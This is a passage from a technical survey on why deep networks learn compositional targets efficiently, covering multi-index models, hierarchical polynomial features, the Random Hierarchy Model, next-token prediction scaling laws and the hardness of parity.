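Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, explain why with two training steps on one example $(x,y)$. If a unit starts with zero weights, the first step makes $w$ proportional to $yx$. When the same example returns, the unit's input is $w\cdot x$, which is proportional to $y\|x\|^2$. For Gaussian inputs $\|x\|^2$ is close to $d$, so with a suitable step size this input is about $cy$ for some constant $c$. The second step then adds a multiple of

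$$y\,\sigma'(cy)\,x.$$

The weights now depend on the correlation between the inputs and a nonlinear function of the label. For $y=z^3-3z$, the average of $yz$ is zero, but the average of $y^3z$ is 324. If $\sigma'$ contains a quadratic term, the second step moves the weights towards the hidden direction. A fresh example would not have this effect, because its input to the unit would be nearly unrelated to its label.

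Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* that two gradient steps on the same batch of order $d$ examples can produce a lasting overlap with many directions that single-pass training misses. For the target $z^3-3z$ with $d=5{,}000$, they found such an overlap after two steps on 15,000 examples, while single-pass training with batches of that size learned nothing. Two steps are not enough when the target is an even function, such as $z^2$. Replacing $z$ with $-z$ then leaves the label unchanged, so no function of the label correlates with $z$.

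Lee and colleagues showed that longer training also learns even polynomials. The difficulty depends on the generative exponent $k^*$, the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can produce. This exponent is at most 2 for every polynomial of one direction, and their method learns all such polynomials from about $d$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. This disproved a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that reusing examples could reduce the number needed only to about $d^{k/2}$. The method trains the two layers separately and gives each unit its own polynomial activation function, but *Repetita Iuvant* (2024) reports a similar effect when ordinary training repeatedly passes through the whole data set.

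For several hidden directions, Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025) combined the two ideas in *The Generative Leap*, transforming the label and using directions already found to help find the next. If the resulting leap is $k^*$, a method based on the eigenvectors of suitable averages succeeds with about $d^{\max(1,k^*/2)}$ examples. They also proved a matching lower bound for a broad class of efficient algorithms. All polynomials and all continuous piecewise linear functions have $k^*\le2$, including deep ReLU networks that depend on a few directions.

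The sign of a product of $t$ hidden variables is an exception, with $k^*=t$. A nonlinear transformation of the label doesn't help, because any function of a label with only two values is also a linear one. With $d=1{,}000$ and $t=6$, learning takes about a billion examples. But Damian and colleagues showed that for any fixed function of the hidden variables, almost every linear mixing of those variables lowers $k^*$ to at most 2. Their result holds $t$ fixed, and its constants can grow exponentially with $t$.

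*Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that gradient descent, training a standard two-layer network one layer at a time, can learn most polynomials that depend on only a few directions in the input. It needs about $d$ examples, where $d$ is the input dimension. Early in training, each step roughly multiplies a unit's weights by a matrix whose large eigenvalues correspond to those hidden directions and whose small ones come from noise.

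Training of the first layer has to stop at the right time. Suppose two hidden directions have eigenvalues 1 and 0.5, and a noise direction has 0.25. After three steps, their relative sizes are 1, 0.125 and 0.016, so the noise has nearly disappeared. After 20 steps, the weaker hidden direction has shrunk to a millionth of the stronger one, and the network has effectively lost it. The theorem excludes targets where some directions become detectable only after the network has learned others.

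### Hidden features that are polynomials

A single layer can compute the hidden quantities above, because each is a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose instead that the target is $g(h(x))$, where $h$ is a polynomial of degree $\ell$ in all $d$ inputs and $g$ is a polynomial of degree $p$. Then $h$ has about $d^\ell$ coefficients, but once the network has learned $h$, it only has to learn $g$, a function of one variable.

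In *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Nichani, Damian and Lee proved that when $h$ is quadratic, a three-layer network can learn the target from about $d^4$ examples, fewer than any earlier guarantee for two-layer networks required. They also constructed a function that gradient descent learns efficiently with three layers but not with two. Later in 2023, Wang, Nichani and Lee reduced the number of examples for quadratic $h$ to about $d^2$ and proved that about $d^\ell$ are enough for a large class of polynomials of degree $\ell$.

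The saving comes from learning $h$ before $g$. If $h$ adds up many small contributions, its values are approximately Gaussian. After rescaling $h$ to have mean 0 and variance 1, we can write

$$g(h)=c_0+c_1h+c_2(h^2-1)+\dots$$

When the labels $g(h)$ are expanded as $c_0+c_1h+\cdots$, the terms after $c_1h$ are nearly uncorrelated with polynomials of degree $\ell$ in the inputs. The best degree-$\ell$ fit to the labels is therefore close to $c_0+c_1h$, so about $d^\ell$ examples are enough to learn $h$. As in a staircase, learning this simple term helps with learning the more complicated ones. The argument fails if $c_1=0$, because the fit then contains no information about $h$. For $d=100$, quadratic $h$ and cubic $g$, the estimate is 10,000 examples, while a fixed kernel needs about $d^6$, or a trillion.

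Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the three-layer results to several quadratic features. *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) adds another level to the target, which computes $M$ random polynomials of degree $\ell$, combines them in a random quadratic expression, and applies $g$ to the result.

Their algorithm replaces gradient descent with a sequence of eigenvector calculations. For each example, it computes all Hermite polynomials of degree $\ell$ in the inputs, about $d^\ell$ numbers, and then averages their pairwise products over the examples, weighted by the label. The eigenvectors of the resulting matrix whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value estimate the $M$ hidden features. The algorithm repeats the calculation on these features to find the quadratic expression, then fits $g$ as a function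 of one variable.

The table gives the number of examples for each kind of target, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last row is partly conjectural.

| Target | Layer-by-layer method | Fixed kernel |
|---|---|---|
| $g$ of one polynomial of degree $\ell$ | $d^\ell$ | $d^{\ell p}$ |
| $g$ of $M$ quadratic features | $d^4+M^p$ | $d^{2p}$ |
| $g$ of a quadratic expression in $M$ features of degree $\ell$ | $M\,d^\ell$ | $d^{2\ell p}$ |

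With $d=100$, ten quadratic features and $g(u)=u$, the last row gives sample sizes of 100,000 for the layer-by-layer method and 100 million for the kernel. In simulations with $d$ between 80 and 140 and $M=\sqrt d$, the error fell when the sample size was near the predicted value.

Tabanelli and colleagues proved that the averages are accurate along the true features when $M$ grows more slowly than $d^{1/3}$, but they only conjecture that the eigenvectors recover those features. Their proof for the next level assumes that the algorithm already has the true features. The simulations support the conjecture beyond the proven range of $M$, but they do not show that gradient descent would do as well. The algorithm also starts with the right kind of polynomial features.

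There are fewer results for deeper networks. Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025) proposed targets for which each added layer should reduce the number of variables that still matter. Tabanelli and colleagues describe this work as showing that deep networks need far fewer examples than any shallow model. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on the 2025 paper, are more cautious. In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, they describe the need for depth as a conjecture and the learning guarantee as partial and conditional.

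### When later layers correct earlier ones

Most of these proofs analyze networks trained one layer at a time, with each layer frozen before the next is trained. Ren and colleagues identify conditions under which this works, and use them to prove that a deep convolutional network can learn the Random Hierarchy Model. The label must correlate with the lower-level features, those features must be identifiable, and the lower layer must not distort them in fitting the higher-level part of the target.

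A small example shows how such distortion arises. For Gaussian inputs, let

$$h=x_1^2+2x_2^2,\qquad f^*=h+0.1\,h^2.$$

If the first layer can produce only quadratic functions, its best fit to the labels is $2x_1^2+4.8x_2^2$ plus a constant. This fit includes part of $h^2$, so the ratio of its coefficients is 2.4 instead of 2. No function of this single feature equals the target, so a second layer cannot correct the error while the first stays frozen.

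Training both layers together can correct an error in the first layer's feature. Suppose the network's output is the sum of the two layers' contributions. As the second layer begins to fit $0.1h^2$, the remainder left for the first layer to fit gets closer to $h$, so the first layer's coefficients move towards the right ratio. The improved feature then helps the second layer fit $0.1h^2$.

Allen-Zhu and Li call this process backward feature correction. They proved that it allows very deep networks to learn a class of targets made of nested quadratic functions. Their networks have residual connections, which carry the output of earlier layers past later ones. The result shows that joint training can succeed where training and freezing one layer at a time fails, but the proof requires a highly specialised training algorithm.

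### Learning which inputs belong together

None of the targets above requires the relevant inputs to be neighbours. For images, a fully connected network would also have to discover locality. Gradient descent from Gaussian weights does not favour individual pixels, and Li and colleagues derived a lower bound from this. However, their bound uses inputs whose distribution does not change under rotation, which is not true of natural images.

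Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) found that fully connected networks can learn local filters from some kinds of data. They trained two-layer networks to distinguish two classes of shift-invariant inputs that differed in correlation length. When the inputs had sharp edges, many filters shrank to small regions that together covered the whole input. The filters resembled those of a convolutional network trained on the same task.

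The filters did not become local for Gaussian inputs with the same pairwise correlations. These correlations fully determine a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, and for shift-invariant inputs their principal components are waves that extend across the whole input. Local filters emerged only when correlations among three or more input components added information. Local pairwise correlations are therefore not enough to produce local filters.

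Neyshabur (2020) changed the training method instead, adding a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights and removing small weights aggressively. The penalty favours filters that use few pixels. For a filter of Euclidean length 1, the sum is 1 if the filter uses a single pixel and $\sqrt d$ if it spreads evenly over all $d$ pixels. Fully connected networks trained this way on images developed local connections and reached about 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a record for such networks at the time. The penalty does not favour neighbouring pixels over distant ones, so the preference for neighbours must have come from the images.

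Sparse connections could also help when the related inputs are not neighbours. In *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann, 2026), each unit has a position in three-dimensional space, and units in adjacent layers connect only if they are close enough. Gradient descent adjusts the positions together with the weights, and moving one unit can change many connections at once. Two units move closer together if a stronger connection between them would reduce the error, and farther apart if a weaker one would.

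Zhou and colleagues tested the method on random compositional targets, mostly with eight inputs and pieces that each took two inputs. The learner received only the inputs and noisy outputs. Fully connected networks needed many more examples than networks with the target's connections built in, so gradient descent alone missed much of the benefit of composition. On 32 targets with randomly chosen graphs, learned connections reduced the average area under the learning curve by 27% compared with fully connected networks. On targets made of separate modules, the reduction was 56%. Fully connected networks did better than learned connections when the target was a single function of many inputs.

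The learned connections partly matched the target's graph, and the advantage grew when the researchers added irrelevant inputs. But a smaller area under the curve does not establish a better exponent, and eight inputs are too few to show how the number of examples needed grows with $d$. The comparison also leaves out the 4,096 additional labelled examples that each method could use to choose its settings, eight times as many as the smallest training set contained.

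The method also outperformed a fully connected network on 16 of 17 tasks that involved predicting how a simulated environment would change, including control, navigation and object manipulation. The gains were least consistent for manipulation.

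## The Random Hierarchy Model, a task where the cost of learning can be calculated

To measure how the number of examples needed for learning grows with $d$, we need a compositional task whose inputs can get longer while its pieces stay the same size. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced such a task, the Random Hierarchy Model, which generates each input from a class label through several levels of random substitution rules. Deep networks learn this task from a number of examples that grows as a power of $d$. We can predict that number by comparing the strength of a correlation with the sampling noise.

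### The rules, with a small example

The model has $n_c$ class labels and $L$ levels of rules. Each label has $m$ rules, each of which can replace it with a tuple of $s$ symbols. Each of these symbols also has $m$ rules, each of which can replace it with $s$ symbols of the next level. After $L$ levels, the result is the input, a string of $d=s^L$ tokens. Every level has its own vocabulary of $v$ symbols. The $m$ tuples that can replace the same symbol are called synonyms. Two different symbols never share a tuple, so a tuple always determines which symbol it replaced.

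To define one instance of the task, we draw its rules at random. To generate an example from that instance, we pick a label and then, at each step, pick one of the $m$ available rules with equal probability. The learner receives the tokens and the label, but not the rules or the intermediate symbols. Here is an instance with two levels of rules, $s=2$ and $n_c=m=v=3$.

| Symbol | Possible replacements |
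|---|---|
| Label A | ab, ac, bc |
| Label B | aa, ba, cb |
| Label C | bb, ca, cc |
| Hidden symbol a | 11, 12, 23 |
| Hidden symbol b | 13, 21, 32 |
| Hidden symbol c | 22, 31, 33 |

Starting from A, we might choose ac, then replace a with 12 and c with 31, which gives the input 1231. Anyone who knows the rules can work backwards, because 12 comes only from a, 31 only from c, and ac only from A. The label is therefore a nested function,

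$$f^*(x)=g_2\big(g_1(x_1,x_2),\,g_1(x_3,x_4)\big),$$

where $g_1$ looks up a pair of tokens in the last three rows and $g_2$ looks up a pair of hidden symbols in the first three. Each piece has $t=s$ inputs. Each node also passes on only one of $v$ symbols, a bottleneck that the outputs of random, infinitely wide deep networks lack.

The task lacks the other properties that could make it easy. It is not smooth, since changing the first token of 1231 from 1 to 2 changes the hidden pair from ac to cc and the label from A to C. The data do not lie near a surface of lower dimension, because all 81 strings of four tokens occur. The learner also cannot ignore any of the four positions, since each affects the label of some string.

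Elchanan Mossel introduced tasks of this general kind in 2016, and Malach and Shalev-Shwartz showed in 2018 that an algorithm based on repeated clustering can learn them. Choosing the rules at random makes it possible to calculate how many examples are needed to learn a typical instance.

### How many examples networks need

Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks on many random instances. The networks were wide enough to fit every training example, and their output scaling put them in the feature-learning regime. The researchers counted a network as having learned the task when its test error was less than a tenth of the error from random guessing.

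Convolutional networks with $L$ hidden layers, whose filters each covered one tuple, needed about

$$n_c\,m^L=n_c\,d^{\,\ln m/\ln s}$$

examples. The vocabulary size $v$ made no difference. By comparison, the number of possible inputs is $n_c\,m^{(d-1)/(s-1)}$, because generating a string takes $(d-1)/(s-1)$ choices of a rule. The table gives both numbers for $n_c=m=v=8$ and $s=2$.

| Levels $L$ | Input length $d$ | Examples needed | Possible inputs |
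|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 512 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | $2.8\times10^{14}$ |
| 5 | 32 | 262,144 | $7.9\times10^{28}$ |

Doubling the input length multiplies the number of examples the network needs by 8 but squares the number of possible inputs. With three levels, the network needs to train on only one in every 4,096 possible inputs.

The error stays near the level of guessing, then drops steeply once there are enough examples. The learning curves are therefore not power laws, and an exponent $\beta$ would not be very informative here. Learning avoids the curse because the number of examples needed grows only as a power of $d$ when $m$ and $s$ are fixed. But that power depends on the number of synonyms, $m$. With $s=2$, it is 3 for $m=8$ and would be 10 for $m=1{,}024$.

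Deep fully connected networks also learned the task without having the tree built into their connections, but they needed about $s^L=d$ times as many training examples. For three levels, this raises the estimate from 4,096 to about 33,000. Making the networks deeper than necessary barely changed the result.

Depth and feature learning seem to be necessary. Fully connected networks with one hidden layer needed a fixed share of all possible inputs even to reduce the error to 70% of that of random guessing. In the lazy regime, a deep convolutional network whose architecture matched the task's tree still made errors after training on nearly all possible inputs. Its error at first fell along with that of the feature-learning network, since a fixed kernel can also use correlations between single patches and the label, but it cannot build new features from those correlations.

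The evidence for these two failures is narrower than the evidence for the successes. Both experiments used $L=s=2$, so every input had four tokens and only the vocabulary varied. Concluding that the number of training examples needed grows exponentially with $d$ requires assuming that the same pattern holds for longer inputs.

### Why the threshold is $n_c m^L$

A learner can discover synonyms by counting how often each tuple appears with each label. In the small example, inputs that start with 11, 12 or 23 all have *a* as their first hidden symbol. That symbol comes first in two of the replacements for A, one for B and none for C.

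| First two tokens | Hidden symbol | Share with label A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11, 12 or 23 | a | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 13, 21 or 32 | b | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 22, 31 or 33 | c | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The learner can sort the nine pairs into three groups without knowing the rules, by putting together pairs that have the same label frequencies. Replacing each pair with its group's name halves the length of the input, and repeating the procedure eventually leads to the label.

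With few examples, sampling noise hides these differences. To find out when they become visible, fix a class and a patch position. The tuple at that position results from $L$ choices, each among $m$ rules, so there are $m^L$ sequences of choices, and they lead to $mv$ different tuples. Each tuple therefore results from $m^L/(mv)$ sequences on average. If we treat the sequences as independent, the actual number varies by about the square root of this average. The relative difference between tuples, which is the signal, is then

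$$\text{signal}\approx\sqrt{\frac{mv}{m^L}}.$$

Among $n$ examples, about $n/(n_cmv)$ have the given class and show the given tuple at that position. A count of this size has a relative error of

$$\text{noise}\approx\sqrt{\frac{n_c\,mv}{n}}.$$

The vocabulary size cancels, and the two are equal at $n=n_cm^L$, the threshold found in the experiments. A longer calculation that does not assume independent sequences gives the same result when $m$ and $n_c$ are large.

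With three levels and every other parameter except $s$ set to 8, 512 sequences lead to 64 tuples, about eight per tuple, so the class frequencies of different tuples differ by about 35%. At 4,096 examples, each combination of class and tuple appears about eight times, so the noise is also 35%. Ten times as many examples would reduce the noise to 11%.

Each extra level between a tuple and the label multiplies the number of examples needed by $m$. The bottom level is farthest from the label, so it needs the most examples. Once the learner has replaced the bottom tuples with hidden symbols, the next level needs only $n_cm^{L-1}$ examples. A training set large enough to learn the bottom level is therefore large enough for all the others, which explains why the error drops all at once.

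As with the staircase functions, learning can start only because the label correlates with a simple part of the input. Random rules almost always produce such correlations, but if the rules are chosen to remove them, the task becomes infeasible even for deep networks.

### One gradient step merges synonyms

Gradient descent can do this counting. Cagnetta and colleagues analysed a network with one hidden layer that receives a single patch, encoded so that each hidden unit $h$ has a separate weight $w_{h,\mu}$ for every tuple $\mu$. All these weights start at 1, and the output weights $u_{h,\alpha}$, one for each class $\alpha$, are random and fixed. In a very wide network the initial output is zero. Up to a constant, the first gradient step then changes the weights by

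$$\Delta w_{h,\mu}=\sum_{\alpha}u_{h,\alpha}\left(\frac{N(\mu,\alpha)}{n}-\frac{N(\mu)}{n_c\,n}\right).$$

$N(\mu)$ is the number of training examples that contain tuple $\mu$, and $N(\mu,\alpha)$ is the number of those with label $\alpha$. The bracket measures how much more often the tuple appears with that label than it would if the two were unrelated.

In the small example, one training step on all 81 inputs changes the weights for 11, 12 and 23 by $(u_A-u_C)/27$ each, leaves those for 13, 21 and 32 unchanged, and changes those for 22, 31 and 33 by $(u_C-u_A)/27$ each. This step is enough to produce the same weight within each group of synonyms and different weights across the three groups. With a smaller training set, the counts are noisy, and the groups become distinct at about $n_cm^L$ examples. Simulations of this one-patch network confirmed the prediction.

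Weight sharing leaves the threshold unchanged. A convolutional network can average the counts over all $s^{L-1}$ patches, which reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{s^{L-1}}$. But averaging reduces the signal by the same factor, because the same tuple favours different labels in different positions. In the example, a pair that comes from $a$ favours label A in the first half of the input and label B in the second half.

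A method that compares a tuple's frequencies in all the classes together needs only about $\sqrt{n_c}\,m^L$ examples, or about 1,450 instead of 4,096 with three levels. Cagnetta and colleagues achieved this reduction by alternating single gradient steps with a clustering algorithm, one layer at a time. It is an open question whether ordinary training of all layers together can match it.

### Trained networks treat synonyms alike

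The one-step analysis covers only the first level of a simplified network. To see whether full networks work the same way, Cagnetta and colleagues measured how much a layer's output changes when synonyms replace all the tuples at one level. They divided the average squared change by the average squared distance between the outputs for two unrelated inputs. A result near zero means the layer no longer distinguishes synonyms.

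These measurements were made on the instance with three levels and $n_c=m=v=8$. The network became insensitive to swaps of bottom-level synonyms from the second layer on, to swaps at the middle level from the third layer on, and to swaps at the top level in the fourth layer, which is the output. All these changes occurred at about the same training-set size as the fall in test error. For instances with other parameters, the second layer's sensitivity curves coincided when the number of examples was divided by $n_cm^L$.

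The first layer cannot do this alone, because its units start with a weighted sum. A filter on two tokens from a vocabulary of eight has 16 weights, but it would have to satisfy 56 equations to give all synonyms the same sum.

### A proof for deep networks

Ren and colleagues proved that a convolutional network with $L$ layers can learn the model from

$$m^{(1+o(1))L}$$

examples, where $o(1)$ stands for a quantity that vanishes as $d$ grows. They assume that no grammatical tuple is too rare and that tuples which are not synonyms have sufficiently different label frequencies. They showed that random rules satisfy these assumptions with high probability when $m$, $v$ and $s$ are all of order $\log d$, provided that the first symbol of each tuple has a uniform distribution. In that range $m^L$ is a power of $d$.

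The method trains one layer at a time, starting at the bottom. Each layer learns to predict the label from the first patch alone, without using the layers above it. The layer first applies a fixed random transformation that makes different tuples nearly orthogonal. Training it is then a ridge regression, so gradient descent is sure to find the best fit. For each tuple, the trained layer outputs approximately the frequency of each label given that tuple. In the small example, it would turn 11, 12 and 23 all into roughly $(2/3,\,1/3,\,0)$. These frequencies identify the hidden symbol, and the next layer takes them as input.

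The model meets all three of Ren and colleagues' conditions for training layer by layer. The label correlates with the tuples at every level, and the hidden symbols are identifiable because their label frequencies differ. A lower layer cannot distort its features, because the label depends on a tuple only through the hidden symbol behind it. Ren and colleagues present the conditions as sufficient for learning but do not claim they are necessary.

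The theorem applies to a network that matches the tree, so the learner must know $s$ in advance. It also concerns large $d$. The full bound contains the additional factor $v^2m^2sL$ and a squared logarithm. For the instance with three levels and $n_c=m=v=8$, setting the unspecified constants to one and allowing a 10% chance of failure gives about 500 million examples, which is 30 times the number of possible inputs. Trained networks need only about 4,000.

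The original experiments suggested that deep networks need about $m^L$ examples and that shallow networks need about $m^d$. Ren and colleagues proved that about $m^L$ examples are enough for deep networks. The lower bound for shallow networks still rests on heuristic arguments and the experiments with four tokens, so there is no proof yet that this task separates deep networks from shallow ones.

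### Rules with unequal frequencies

Some real features are more common than others. Cagnetta and colleagues expected unequal rule frequencies to produce several characteristic training-set sizes instead of one. In 2025, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart studied rule frequencies that follow a power law.

The signal-to-noise argument gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose that only the bottom-level rules differ in frequency, and consider a tuple whose rule has probability $p$ instead of $1/m$. About $np/(n_cv)$ examples have a given class and show this tuple in a given position. Its signal depends only on the hidden symbol above it and so does not change. Balancing signal and noise gives

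$$n\approx\frac{n_c\,m^{L-1}}{p}.$$

With $n_c=m=8$ and three levels, a rule of probability $1/8$ takes 4,096 examples to learn, as before, and one of probability $1/80$ takes 40,960. If there are many bottom-level rules, and the $k$-th most common has a probability proportional to $k^{-(1+a)}$, then the rules too rare to learn from $n$ examples have a total probability of order $n^{-a/(1+a)}$. The error should therefore fall gradually, as a power of $n$. In this estimate, the exponent depends only on the rule frequencies, and the depth of the tree affects the prefactor.

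### Trees of irregular shape

In the original model, every tuple has the same length, so the learner can know where each one begins. Sentences lack this regularity. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) lets each symbol have $m_2$ rules that produce pairs and $m_3$ rules that produce triples. The generator chooses a pair with probability $p_2$ and a triple otherwise, so inputs have between $2^L$ and $3^L$ tokens.

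The learner now has to work out which tokens belong together. Two neighbouring tokens may be a complete pair, part of a triple, or the end of one tuple and the start of the next. Parley and colleagues describe an algorithm that resolves this ambiguity by measuring how strongly each pair of adjacent tokens correlates with the label, averaged over all positions. With a large vocabulary, true pairs have much stronger correlations than accidental ones. The algorithm sorts the true pairs into groups of synonyms, subtracts their contribution from the correlations of triples, and assigns the true triples to the same groups. It then replaces the tuples with hidden symbols and moves up a level.

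Parley and colleagues proved that this method recovers the rules when the correlations are known exactly and $v$ is very large. Estimating the correlations accurately enough takes about

$$\left(\frac{p_2^2}{2}\right)^{1-L}v\,m_3\,m_2^{L-1}$$

examples, and they conjecture that deep networks need the same number. There are usually many more rules for triples than for pairs, so the clearest signal comes from parts of the tree where every rule above the bottom level produces a pair. The first factor accounts for how rarely this happens. With $v=8$, $m_2=2$, $m_3=16$, $p_2=1/2$ and three levels, the estimate is about 33,000.

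For data with three levels and a quarter of all pairs and triples in use, the formula predicts growth proportional to $v^5$. In experiments with convolutional networks, the learning curves for different vocabularies coincided after rescaling by that amount. Transformers also followed the predicted scaling, though only in tests where few tuples were in use and ambiguity was rare. When most tuples were in use and many inputs were compatible with several labels, convolutional networks reached the lowest achievable loss.

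### Predicting the next token

Language models learn from text without class labels, by predicting tokens. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) studies the simplest version of this task, predicting the last token of a string from all the others. The trees again have a regular shape, so the number of tokens is $d=s^L$.

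The useful signal is now the correlation between the last token and tuples elsewhere in the string, which weakens with distance along the tree. A network first learns to use the last token's immediate neighbours. It then learns hidden symbols that summarise longer and longer stretches of the context, and the loss falls in steps. Let $f=m/v^{s-1}$ be the fraction of all tuples that the rules use. The number of examples needed to use hidden symbols up to $\ell$ levels above the tokens is about

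$$\frac{v\,m^{2\ell+1}}{1-f}\ \text{ for transformers},\qquad\frac{v\,m^{\ell+2}}{1-f}\ \text{ for convolutional networks}.$$

For $v=16$, $m=4$ and $s=2$, reaching the third level takes about 350,000 examples with a transformer and 22,000 with a convolutional network.

Weight sharing causes this difference, although it did not affect the one-step analysis of classification, where all patches are equally far from the label. In last-token prediction, nearby patches correlate much more strongly with the target than distant ones do. A convolutional network can learn the bottom-level rules from nearby patches and apply them everywhere. It can then learn the next level from the correlation between the last token and distant hidden symbols, which is stronger than the last token's correlation with the distant tokens themselves. A network without weight sharing has to learn the same bottom-level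 rules again at distant positions, where the correlations are weaker.

Each level learned multiplies the gap between the loss and its lowest possible value by about $f$. With the formulas above, this means the gap shrinks as a power law in $n$, with exponent $\ln(1/f)/(2\ln m)$ for transformers and twice that for convolutional networks. For $v=16$ and $m=4$, the exponents are $1/2$ and 1. They apply to cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting tokens, not to squared error.

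Four-layer networks trained on four-level trees followed both predictions for several values of $m$ and $v$. Cagnetta and colleagues also trained locally connected networks, which do not share weights. These improved as fast as the convolutional networks for the first two steps in the loss, then slowed to the transformers' rate, which supports the explanation.

### Learning from a network's own representations

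Training on class labels and training on tokens both get harder as the tree gets deeper, because the target stays at one level while the model has to learn the others. Class labels are far from the bottom-level tuples, and tokens are far from the high-level symbols. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) examines methods in which the target moves up the tree as the model learns each level.

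Their algorithm uses each tuple to predict a symbol in a neighbouring tuple whose parent is a sibling of its own parent. Synonyms lead to the same prediction, so the algorithm groups tuples with similar predictions and replaces each tuple with the name of its group. It then repeats the procedure on the shorter string. The tuple and the symbol it predicts are now both one level higher, so they are as far apart in the tree as before. Every level therefore needs about the same number of examples, $v\,m^3$, and the same training set can be used for all of them.

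Korchinski and colleagues proved this result, up to logarithmic factors, for rules that make no tuple too rare and give different hidden symbols sufficiently different predictions. They also assume that the grouping step tolerates small errors. The table compares the three kinds of training for $v=n_c=16$, $m=4$ and $s=2$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| What the learner predicts | Examples | $L=4$, $d=16$ | $L=8$, $d=256$ |
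|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | $n_c\,m^L$ | 4,096 | 1,048,576 |
| Tokens | $v\,m^{L+1}$ | 16,384 | 4,194,304 |
| Its own hidden symbols | $v\,m^3$ | 1,024 | 1,024 |

With $m$, $v$ and $s$ fixed, the only dependence on $d$ is through the logarithm of $L$. This comes very close to the strongest of the three meanings of defeating the curse. But the procedure recovers only the hidden symbols below the label. Unlabelled strings contain no information about which top-level tuples belong to the same class, so classification takes about $vm$ additional labelled examples, or 64 in the table.

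Neural networks can achieve the same scaling. Korchinski and colleagues built one from a stack of modules that predict and group, and trained it by gradient descent. The number of examples it needed grew as $m^{2.9}$, with an uncertainty of about 0.4 in the exponent. This number did not change as the number of levels rose from three to seven.

They found a power of 2.8, with similar uncertainty, for data2vec. In this existing method, a network receives part of an input and predicts the representations that a slowly updated copy of itself computes from the whole input. They explain the result by arguing that whenever the copy acquires new hidden symbols, these become part of the target, so the prediction task moves up a level. The argument assumes that gradient descent will extract any correlation strong enough to detect, so it is not a proof for data2vec.

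Transformers of the same size needed about $v\,m^{L+1}$ examples when they predicted hidden tokens instead of the last token. This is fewer than they needed for last-token prediction, and about as many as convolutional networks needed for that task. A likely reason is that the hidden tokens were at random positions, so the transformers received a strong nearby signal everywhere in the string.

### Context length and reasoning

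In *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws*, Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues (2026) study another hierarchical model. They bound the context length, which is how much of a string of $d$ tokens a model must be able to see in order to generate such strings correctly. These bounds do not give the number of training examples.

In their model, each symbol in a tree passes a noisy copy of itself to each of its $s$ children, and the symbols at the bottom form the string. In one version the symbols are $\pm1$, and each child copies its parent with probability $\rho$ and otherwise takes a random value. A generator with a short context produces passages that are plausible but too weakly correlated with one another, so the sum of all the tokens varies too little from string to string. When $s\rho^2>1$, the variance of the sum is too small by a factor of about $s\rho^2$ for each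 level of the tree that the context does not cover. With $s=3$, $\rho=0.9$ and a context of 243 out of 6,561 tokens, it is about 14 times too small.

A second version requires each symbol to differ from its parent. If $s$ is large enough relative to the number of symbols, a generator with a limited context almost always produces a string that no tree could have generated. Gaitonde and colleagues conclude that correct generation requires a context proportional to $d$. For simplicity, their proofs assume a generator that writes one block of the tree at a time, while their experiments use ordinary transformers that write token by token.

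A generator that can also write notes to itself needs far less, because it only has to record the symbols on the path from the root of the tree to its current position and a few of their neighbours. These notes take a number of bits proportional to $\log d$, and Gaitonde and colleagues proved that they are enough to generate strings with exactly the right probabilities.

In experiments on the $\pm1$ version, transformers that wrote such notes closely matched the true variance for strings of 6,561 tokens with a context of only 64 tokens. On the second version, with strings of 4,096 tokens, they almost always produced valid strings, while transformers with short contexts and no notes almost never did. The training data for the note-writing transformers included the correct notes, which contain the hidden symbols, so they did not have to discover the tree from the tokens alone.

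## When compositional structure does not make learning feasible

Deep networks can start learning the Random Hierarchy Model because the label correlates with small groups of tokens. Some targets, the simplest being parity, have pieces just as small but lack such correlations. A hundred or so examples may then contain enough information to identify the target, yet gradient descent makes no progress.

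### Parity

Let the inputs be $\pm1$, with all combinations equally likely. The parity of a set $S$ of inputs is their product,

$$f^*(x)=\prod_{i\in S}x_i,$$

and the learner has to find $S$. Multiplying two values of $\pm1$ is the same as taking the exclusive or (XOR) of two bits, so a parity of $k$ inputs is a binary tree of $k-1$ two-input XORs.

If the labels contain no errors, linear algebra finds $S$ quickly. Write each input as $x_i=(-1)^{b_i}$ and the label as $(-1)^c$, where $b_i$ and $c$ are 0 or 1. Let $s_i$ be 1 if input $i$ is in $S$ and 0 otherwise. Each example then gives one linear equation in the $d$ unknowns:

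$$b_1s_1+b_2s_2+\dots+b_ds_d=c\pmod 2.$$

With $d+10$ random examples, these equations have a single solution with probability above 99.9%, and Gaussian elimination finds it in about $d^3$ steps. For $d=100$, this takes 110 examples and about a million steps.

However, the label is uncorrelated with every function that leaves out even one member of $S$, because the missing input is equally likely to be $1$ or $-1$ and decides the sign of the product. Someone who knows 49 of 50 relevant inputs can therefore predict no better than chance. A learner that tries to build the tree from the bottom up cannot tell a correct pair of inputs from a wrong one. In the terms used earlier for gradient descent, the leap equals the size of $S$.

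### Learning from averages

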